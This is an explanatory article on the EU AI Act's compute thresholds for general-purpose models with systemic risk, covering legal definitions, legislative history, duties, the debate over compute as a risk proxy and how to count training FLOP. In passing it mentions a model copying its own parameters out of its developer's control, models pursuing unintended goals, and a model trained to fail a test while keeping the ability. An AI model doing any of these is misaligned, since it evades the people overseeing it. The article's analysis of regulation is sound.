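# Legal Thresholds for General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk

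## What the line separates and what follows from crossing it

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of it covers uses of AI, banning a few, putting strict conditions on those lawmakers considered high-risk, and requiring some transparency for others. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots and many other products. The Act puts the most capable of these in a stricter class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their developers must test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. A model usually enters this class because its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold above which the law presumes that it belongs there.

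### The terms

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. The definition applies however the model is released, but excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before any release. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, free or for payment. It need not be European. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat even internal use as placing on the market if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the Union.

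The line is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Developers train a model by running it over large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes, not a speed, although some commentary on the Act writes "FLOP/s", which means operations per second. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would need less than twelve days.

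High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. A systemic risk is a risk that is specific to such capabilities and can spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

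So the meaning of systemic risk depends on the meaning of high-impact capabilities, which depends on what the best models can do at the time. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, called these definitions tautological and asked whether a danger already known from smaller models could ever count. The example was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's safety report listed risks including hallucination, bias, disinformation and weapons proliferation, most of which had already appeared in weaker models. If "specific to" is read literally, a regulator would have to ignore those earlier risks. The legislators can hardly have intended that, since the preamble lists the spread of false and discriminatory content among the systemic risks, but a provider could still use the wording to argue that such risks don't count.

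### Two ways into the stricter class

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives two grounds for classifying a model as having systemic risk. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the authorities are to judge with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under paragraph 1(b), it qualifies if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses a list of criteria that, as it explains elsewhere, includes the number of users and the model's access to tools.

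The legal test is capability, and paragraph 2 treats training compute as evidence of it. If a model's cumulative training compute, which covers more than the main training run, exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, but the provider may try to show otherwise. Techzine, a trade publication, slightly overstated this rule in 2023 when it reported that models above 10^25 FLOP fall into the category.

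On the Commission's reading, a model enters the class as soon as it meets either ground for classification, so a model with top capabilities is included whether it took 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP to train. At 10^24 FLOP, however, its provider has no duty to notify anyone. Until the Commission adds other indicators, that duty arises only when a model crosses the compute threshold or when someone heavily modifies a model already in the class. In practice, then, the compute threshold determines most classifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* even labels the capability ground the "compute threshold condition".

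The Commission treats high-impact capabilities as a standard that rises as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it. A model that was among the best in 2023 may have fallen far behind since, but it remains above the threshold because its training compute has not changed.

### The lower line at 10^23

A lower figure helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Act's articles give no number for this, but its preamble says that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count. The Commission wanted a test that small developers could apply easily, so its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter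 model on a large amount of data.

The April 2025 consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22, as the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it to 10^23 after reviewing its reference examples. The examples below that level were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it thought unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

The threshold has exceptions on both sides. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is well above it and produces text, but is not general-purpose because it does one narrow job. A chess or weather model trained with the same compute fails an earlier part of the test, because it generates neither language nor pictures from text. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it is broadly competent.

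The two figures also differ in legal weight. Parliament and the member states wrote 10^25 into the statute, while 10^23 appears only in guidelines. The guidelines do not bind providers, and the Court of Justice could reject them, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model that falls between the two figures, which are a factor of one hundred apart, ordinarily carries only the basic duties.

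### What a provider must do on each side

The basic duties are in *Article 53* (European Commission edition), and the extra ones are in *Article 55* (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu). The table sets them side by side, along with the duties to appoint a representative in the EU and to notify the Commission, which come from neighbouring articles.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, free and open-source | Model with systemic risk |
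|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU (non-EU providers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission on crossing 10^25 FLOP | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
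| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

Providers of ordinary models mostly have to keep records and disclose information. They must document how they tested their models and what they found, but Article 53 does not require them to look for dangerous capabilities.

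Providers of models above the line must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, whether these come from developing, releasing or using a model. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A serious incident can be a death, a major disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement of fundamental rights. The AI Office also counts serious security breaches, including a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control.

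The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds general ability, and expects developers to assess its risks from then until the model goes out of use. Because developers allocate computing power well in advance, they can usually foresee that a run will cross 10^25 FLOP. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, so the notification can be due before training starts.

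Crossing the line adds the most duties for open-source developers. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a genuinely free licence, and earns no money from access to it, the Act exempts that developer from the documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative. The reasoning is that an open release already gives outsiders much of what the documents would contain. The copyright policy and training summary are still required, since published parameters reveal little about the training data. The exemption ends once the model counts as having systemic risk. Publishing a model's parameters lets others inspect it, but it does not amount to a risk assessment. A developer based outside the EU who crosses the line therefore goes from two of the duties in the table to all ten.

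### How the line entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained none of this. Kutterer recounts that its drafters had narrow models in mind and wanted model suppliers only to cooperate with the firms that built finished systems. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. Its text would have let model developers escape regulation by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms. Parliament, which had more time to react, voted in June 2023 for duties on all "foundation models", the term used at the time, including duties to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

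The two institutions and the Commission then had to agree on one text. A two-tier scheme emerged as the compromise, with light duties for all such models and heavier ones for "high-impact" models. TIME, citing a Parliament official, credited the idea to the Commission; Bareis (2023) attributed it to Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council. The talks stalled on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models. Eight days later the three governments circulated a joint paper. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the paper called for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law.

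Industry was split when Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, surveyed the positions on 1 December. The French developer Mistral AI complained loudly about the burden of compliance, and other developers opposed the two tiers through the trade association DigitalEurope. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. Many such firms build on other companies' models, and rules that covered only finished products would have left the compliance work to them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also argued for binding rules, as did civil society groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute.

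Final negotiations opened on the afternoon of 6 December 2023. Within the first 22 hours, the parties agreed on rules for foundation models, and Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The three governments did not get the code of conduct they wanted in place of law, although the Act lets providers use a code of practice to show that they comply. Two days after the deal was concluded, the jurist Philipp Hacker, in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), called it extremely important but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open source.

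Negotiators settled on the number late. According to Kutterer, they discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a 100,000-fold range, before choosing 10^25. Few models can have exceeded it then. Kutterer described the rules as aimed at a small number of players and assumed that GPT-4 was above the threshold, though OpenAI had not published its training compute.

### Dates, powers and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers with models already on the market that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not penalize providers during the first year because its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

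The European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. Under *Article 101*, in the Commission's edition, the ceiling is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is EUR 15 million for any company with a turnover below EUR 500 million. The same ceiling applies to a provider that withholds information or refuses the Commission access to a model. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined whether or not their models are classified as having systemic risk. The Court of Justice may cancel, lower or raise the fines. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

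The European Commission intends to begin with technical talks with providers rather than fines. In its notice on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it described these talks as its "first tool of choice" and reserved its formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough. Most of the relevant providers had by then signed the code of practice.

The EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes included definitions of small and mid-sized companies, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* marks as new. Article 51 did not change, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 has the same two grounds for classification and the same 10^25 threshold as the original.

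### The regulator's tasks and the two possible errors

Whoever sets a threshold has to choose what to measure and write counting rules clear enough that two honest developers would report the same total for the same work. Developers learn to get more out of each computing operation, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and someone needs the power and the data to change it. Direct tests of capability can serve as a check on the threshold if they are good enough. Some providers will object that their model is harmless, and some models below the threshold will need individual decisions. Some developers will plan their training or corporate structure around the rule.

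A harmless model can cross the line. Its provider then pays for evaluations, security and incident reporting that protect nobody, and the AI Office spends staff time on the case. Stanford CRFM expected such costs to be marginal compared with the cost of building and running a high-impact model, but admitted that it could not quantify them with confidence. It also assumed a tier based on demonstrated impact in society, so its estimate applies less well to a model that has crossed a compute threshold but has hardly any users.

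A dangerous model can also fall below the line. Its provider then has to give the authorities some documentation and a copyright policy, but nobody has to test the model for dangers before its release.

According to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Raising a threshold excludes more harmless models but also misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the opposite, so a regulator needs a better predictor to reduce both errors at once. To correct these errors, the Act lets providers contest the presumption that their model belongs in the class and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. The first remedy will probably work better, because a provider whose model is wrongly included knows about it and has every reason to object. The provider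 of a dangerous model below the threshold has no such reason, so the Commission or its scientific panel will have to find that model themselves.

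## Choosing what the threshold measures

The Act's legal test is a model's capability, which nobody can measure directly, so lawmakers chose training compute as a proxy. They could have chosen the model's size, its test scores or its number of users instead, and anyone reviewing the threshold should know the advantages and disadvantages of switching to one of these.

### Criteria for a legal measure

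The threshold should measure something that tracks risk, since the duties it triggers exist to reduce risk. Regulators should be able to know the measure before release, because an evaluation that starts when millions of people already have the model comes late. Outsiders should be able to check it, or the authority has to rely on what the company it supervises reports. It should take little effort to apply, because every developer near the threshold must do so, including those with harmless models. It should also be hard for a developer to lower the number without making the model less dangerous.

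These criteria conflict. Past harm, for example, is excellent evidence of risk, but it comes too late. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) rates eleven possible measures on criteria much like these, and the table gives its ratings for the main candidates. The paper does not rate developer spending, so that row is an inference. A firm's spending indicates what it could afford to train but is weak evidence about any one model, and auditors can check the total more easily than how it was divided among projects.

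| Measure | Tracks risk | Known before release | Outsiders can check | Cheap to apply | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Yes, even before training | High | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | Yes, even before training | High | High | Medium |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Yes, even before training | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
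| Benchmark scores and other capability tests | Medium to high | Yes, but not before training | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |
| Estimated risk | High | Yes, even before training | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | Sometimes | Medium | High | High |
| Developer spending | Low to medium | Yes, even before training | Medium | Medium to high | Medium |

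Heim and Koessler called their ratings a first pass, and some look generous. They rated capability tests "medium" for ease of measurement, yet described such testing as very challenging because small changes in a prompt can alter the result and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. They rated counting users "high", but that is possible only once a product is in use.

Compute rates at best medium as an indicator of risk, but the measures that rate higher have other drawbacks. Risk estimates can be made early but are extremely hard to do well, capability tests need a trained model, and user counts usually need a released one. The other early measures, parameter count and amount of training data, are weaker than compute. Parameters are easy to count, but developers can remove some after training with little loss of ability. Some designs also use only part of the model for each input,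 so parameters can increase greatly without a matching increase in capability. The amount of data is countable too, but data quality has no standard measure. Compute captures much of both parameter count and data amount because it grows in proportion to each.

### From compute to risk

The case for using compute rests on scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how wrong those predictions are. Researchers who trained models of increasing size found that loss falls fairly smoothly as compute rises. The curve is roughly a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. Developers can therefore fit the curve to small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

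Heim and Koessler then argue that models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and that more capable models can cause more harm. People can misuse these models for more dangerous purposes, and the models may pursue goals their developers did not intend. People also use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure or a bias affects more people.

Each connection is only approximate. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of these, performance improved again at still larger scale. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss declines gradually. Risk also depends on conditions outside the model, such as how many attackers want to use it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

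The practical advantages of measuring training compute are stronger. Developers know the figure in advance, so a regulator can ask for good security during training, before anyone has a chance to steal the parameters. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that keeps its methods fixed cannot cut compute without getting a weaker model, whereas it could train a model to fail a particular test while keeping the underlying ability.

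Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated, using an optimistic rental price, that renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A compute threshold therefore excludes most academics and small firms, but it excludes fewer each year because the computation a dollar buys on chips used for AI doubles about every 2.1 years, according to an estimate they cite.

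### A filter, followed by finer tests

Because compute is such a crude measure, Heim and Koessler would let a compute threshold trigger only requirements that are fairly cheap and reversible. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the safeguards it needs should depend on the results. Precautions such as tighter security can begin at the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. The EU's Digital Services Act works similarly for online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends largely on how an employer uses it, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

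Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe what should come after the filter. They give a separate job to each of three thresholds:

- A compute threshold picks out models for scrutiny.
- A capability threshold names something a model can do, such as give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, at which its developer must add safeguards or stop.
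- A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable.

Other industries already use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. An AI equivalent might limit how much a system raises the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

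Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the best of the three in principle, because they refer to harm itself and can apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A company that may release a model only if the estimated risk is low also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

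Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then identifies the ways a model could contribute to harm, and looks for the level of capability at which the risk would become unacceptable without safeguards. Developers test whether their models have reached that level. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want them to inform the choice of capability threshold but not determine it.

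Both papers judged the AI Act broadly consistent with this scheme, which seems a little generous. Crossing 10^25 FLOP leads to notification and evaluation, as they recommend, but it also brings duties to mitigate systemic risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler answered that codes of practice could make the safeguards depend on test results. Even so, a provider whose model proves harmless keeps all these duties unless it rebuts the presumption, which Article 52 provides for only "exceptionally". Because the EU threshold does more than filter models, errors in the proxy have greater consequences than they would under Heim and Koessler's design.

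### The objection that compute predicts risk poorly

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. At the time, she headed the research lab of Cohere, a developer with an interest in how governments regulate models. Cohere turned the essay into advice for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

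Much of the evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Hooker credits better data, training on the outputs of stronger models and other techniques that add little compute. But size here means the number of parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text may use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. These comparisons therefore count more heavily against a parameter threshold than against a compute threshold.

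The argument from improvements after training is harder to answer. A developer can improve a trained model by letting it reason at length, having it produce many answers and keeping the best, or connecting it to a search engine. Heim and Koessler accept an estimate that enhancements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler reply that large models benefit from the same techniques, and from some of them more than small models do, so the ranking by compute should mostly stay the same. Compute would then still be useful for finding the most capable models of a given year, but an enhanced model below the threshold could reach an ability that lawmakers had associated with models above it.

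Hooker also doubts that anyone can determine the right compute threshold. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but legislators want to know when a dangerous ability will appear. Performance at writing code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically, and researchers often fit their curves to fewer than a hundred models. Hooker found no explanation in any of the policies examined for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number.

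Another complaint is that a compute threshold ignores safety work. It treats two models trained with the same number of operations alike, even if only one has had safety training. This would be a serious defect in a rule that assigns final safeguards, but it seems right for a filter that selects models for scrutiny, because the regulator needs that scrutiny to find out whether the safety training works.

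Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Fixed cut-offs suit stable quantities such as birth weight, but the distribution of AI models shifts every year. Regulators would examine roughly the top 5 to 10% of models on an index that combines several measures, possibly grouping models by type. This would guarantee attention to some models already in use.

### The reply, and the models a filter misses

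Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects compute's role as a first filter. A first filter can be a poor measure of risk and still be better than any alternative. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, conceded that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones but pointed out that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Hooker's index would be hard to use as a first filter. Any benchmark in it needs a trained model, so it could not trigger notification or security measures before training, and a developer could not be sure of its percentile until its competitors had reported.

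Some sceptics accept part of this. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* considered compute adequate for making the largest American developers talk to their government, but probably ineffective for rules that impose costs on developers. This is close to Heim and Koessler's own distinction, and it leaves in dispute whether compute is a suitable trigger for the EU's heavier duties.

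Heim and Koessler's reply works better for false alarms than for misses. Tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but the law does not require tests below it, so a dangerous model there can be missed. The fact that every other filter would have missed more does little to solve this problem. Hooker expected such misses to become more common as small models improved. A regulator who fully accepts Heim and Koessler's argument may still need another way to reach models below the threshold.

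The law leaves systemic risk vague, so it is also hard to check how well compute tracks it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" in the Act functions less as a concrete threshold than as a proxy for uncertainty about general-purpose models. If so, researchers can test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, but not whether it predicts systemic risk, because there is no agreed outcome to test against.

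### Whether a compute line favours some technologies

EU lawmakers often try to regulate what a product does and let its makers choose the technology. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, object that the compute thresholds abandon this principle. They wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. Amazon and Microsoft, both CERRE members, supported the project but are not responsible for its contents.

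Suppose two companies build equally capable models, one through an enormous training run and the other through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The threshold may cover only the first, even though the distilled model has probably inherited some dangers from the large one it learned from. The law then gives developers a reason to prefer distillation. Meyers and colleagues add that companies and officials will spend their effort on working out whether the threshold covers a model, or on gaming it, instead of on the risks.

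They suggest the number of users as a more neutral measure and expect the AI Office to need simple proxies less as it gains experience. EU merger law keeps simple thresholds because it must sort many deals from across the economy. Few companies build models that might carry systemic risk, so the AI Office could eventually assess them more directly.

The objection is sound where different training methods lead to similar capabilities. In other respects compute is fairly neutral because, as Hooker notes, the number of operations stays the same whatever hardware performs them. The Act could have been more neutral by counting operations of every kind. It mentions only floating-point operations, while the American executive order of 2023 also covered integer operations. Heim and Koessler preferred the broader wording in case training methods change.

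A user count would fix the bias between methods, but it is available only after release and does not reflect dangers such as the theft of an unreleased model. It makes more sense as an addition to compute than as a replacement.

### How the arguments have fared since 2025

Hooker's argument about improvements outside the main training run has become stronger. Meyers and colleagues attribute recent advances mainly to methods that complement scale, including distillation and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can teach it to reason. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and computation at the time of use among the main threats to compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler said that compute would lose value if the main training run became less important, though they expected this to happen gradually. The Act partly addresses this problem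 by counting training that improves a model before release, but it does not count the computation used to run the model afterwards.

Little has changed on prediction. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that a later essay by Hooker repeats the claim that scaling laws reliably predict only loss. Slower growth in compute could also weaken the filter. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI says larger training runs have driven progress since 2020 and expects their growth to slow. If the gap in compute between the largest runs and the rest stops growing, differences in compute will explain less of the difference between leading models.

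Hooker's complaint that the thresholds would affect almost no models now looks wrong. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that had officially crossed 10^25 FLOP, plus a few that outsiders estimated had done so. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Covering too many models may now be a bigger problem than covering too few. The projected growth weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that a compute threshold spares smaller developers. It may also weaken CERRE's expectation that the AI Office can assess models individually, although one provider can account for many of the models in the forecast.

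Verification looks harder than the "high" rating in the table suggests. A study in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* examines the difficulties of checking both declared and undeclared training runs. A cloud company can confirm a customer's usage when a regulator asks, but if a run is undeclared, the regulator may not know whom to ask.

The Commission has kept compute as a measure while looking for others to add to it. In its 2025 guidelines, it calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but the most suitable approach at present. In October of that year, the European Commission (2025) presented six outside studies, including one that proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities. Another, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely a model spreads, since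 some harms, such as those from bias, matter more when many people use the model.

The guidelines also include an annex on how to count FLOP, which weakens Hooker's charge that no policy explained this. Meyers and colleagues read the annex and still found the thresholds less clear-cut than one might imagine.

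## Counting the training compute

To learn whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, its provider adds up the operations used to train it. The Act contains little guidance on how to count them. Under its preamble, the total includes computation for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation (having a model write training material) and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples). The practical rules for counting are in an annex to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025.

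Those rules still appear to be current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the same 10^23 criterion, although it dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another. The European Commission's page dates them to 18 July 2025.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, also asked outside experts how to count training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that mostly agree with the Commission's. Where the two sets of rules differ, the choice between them can determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

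### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes any compute that directly helps to update the parameters. The Commission did not attempt a complete list of what to count because training methods change too quickly.

Erben and colleagues call their approach "inclusionary-by-default". A provider starts by assuming that a technique counts. The provider may leave out the computation only if it neither directly updates the final model's parameters nor creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state.

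| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's trial answers | Counts under the general rule | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Need not count | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
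| Training the teacher model in distillation | Need not count | Does not count if the teacher stays fixed |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers | Need not count | Counts only if the two models train each other |
| Merging several models into one | All training behind the combined parameters counts | A shared base counts once, plus the separate training of each model |
| Using several existing models as the starting point for a new one | All training behind them counts | Only the largest one's training counts |
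| Discarded experiments | Need not count | Does not count |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | Need not count | Does not count |

Pre-training has usually accounted for most of the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of pre-training. But the later stages are not always negligible. They also cite an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 20% of its training compute after pre-training. At that share, a provider that spends 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training uses about 1.06 × 10^25 in total.

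Much of this later work is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many trial answers. The annex does not mention the technique by name, but both sets of rules count the computation used to generate these answers, because the technique clearly contributes to capabilities and the answers depend on the model's current state. Leaving them out could omit most of the computation. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it only about 10^11, so more than 99% of the computation went into producing the data.

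The sharpest disagreement concerns ordinary synthetic data. If a developer has a model write 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the computation for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues would count none of it. They argue that a dataset that any developer could reuse resembles a collection of human writing, and that an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text. One dataset they describe came from 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute is undisclosed. They concede that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so a provider would be unwise to rely on their way of counting.

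In distillation, the student's provider does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher, even if it trained the teacher itself. This is why Meyers and colleagues complain that the threshold favours distilled models. Erben and colleagues do, however, count the compute used to run the teacher when it supplies probabilities for the student to imitate, and the Commission's rule on private synthetic data probably leads to the same result.

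Both sets of rules leave out failed experiments. The Commission excludes them because they improve the model only through lessons learnt by humans. A company that spends heavily on research to find a more efficient training recipe therefore reports only the compute used by the final recipe. This is sensible if the aim is to describe one model, but less so if the aim is to find the companies with the most resources. Erben and colleagues advise against a similar exemption for safety training, because safety training is hard to separate from training that improves capabilities.

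They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of small items if these together make up less than 20% of the total and the regulator has not asked about them. The Commission makes no such allowance.

For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, so a small developer does not have to work out how much compute it used to generate synthetic data.

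### Two methods of estimation

The hardware method starts from the chips. The provider multiplies the number of chips, N, by the time they ran in seconds, L, by the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, H, and by the utilisation, U, which is the share of that peak the chips actually achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

Chips never run at peak speed for long, because they wait for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% of peak as the usual range for language models. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

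The architecture method starts from the model. For many language models, the total is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the words and fragments of words into which developers divide text. The six comes from the way training works. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, costs about twice as much. That makes two operations plus four. When a developer freezes some of the parameters and trains only the rest, the frozen ones need about four operations per token instead of six.

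A provider can use the architecture method to attribute operations to a particular stage or technique, and can apply it before training, once it has settled the model's size and data. The hardware method captures everything that ran on the chips, including the trial answers in reinforcement learning that a simple 6 × P × D estimate would miss. However, it cannot easily separate work that counts from work that does not when both share a chip. It also does not help with computation on someone else's hardware, such as that used to generate synthetic data bought from a company that sells access to a closed model.

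The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit numbers does not lower the count, although it takes less time.

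### Two worked examples

Meta published the inputs for Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model is dense, meaning that it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is almost four times the threshold, and it matches the total Meta reported.

For the hardware method, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which is 1.11 × 10^11 seconds. The chip's peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format Meta used. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage, so 41% is a fair assumption:

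(1.11 × 10^11) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 19% more than the first estimate. The chip-hours may include work outside the main run, and the short formula omits some operations. A more detailed architectural calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25. None of these differences affects whether the model exceeds the threshold, because even 20% utilisation would put it at 2.2 × 10^25.

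DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has a different design. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters perform operations, so the calculation is

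6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or one third of the threshold. Someone who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6.0 × 10^25 and conclude that the model was far above the line. The annex invites this mistake a little, because it defines P as the total number of parameters, although it restricts the formula to dense models.

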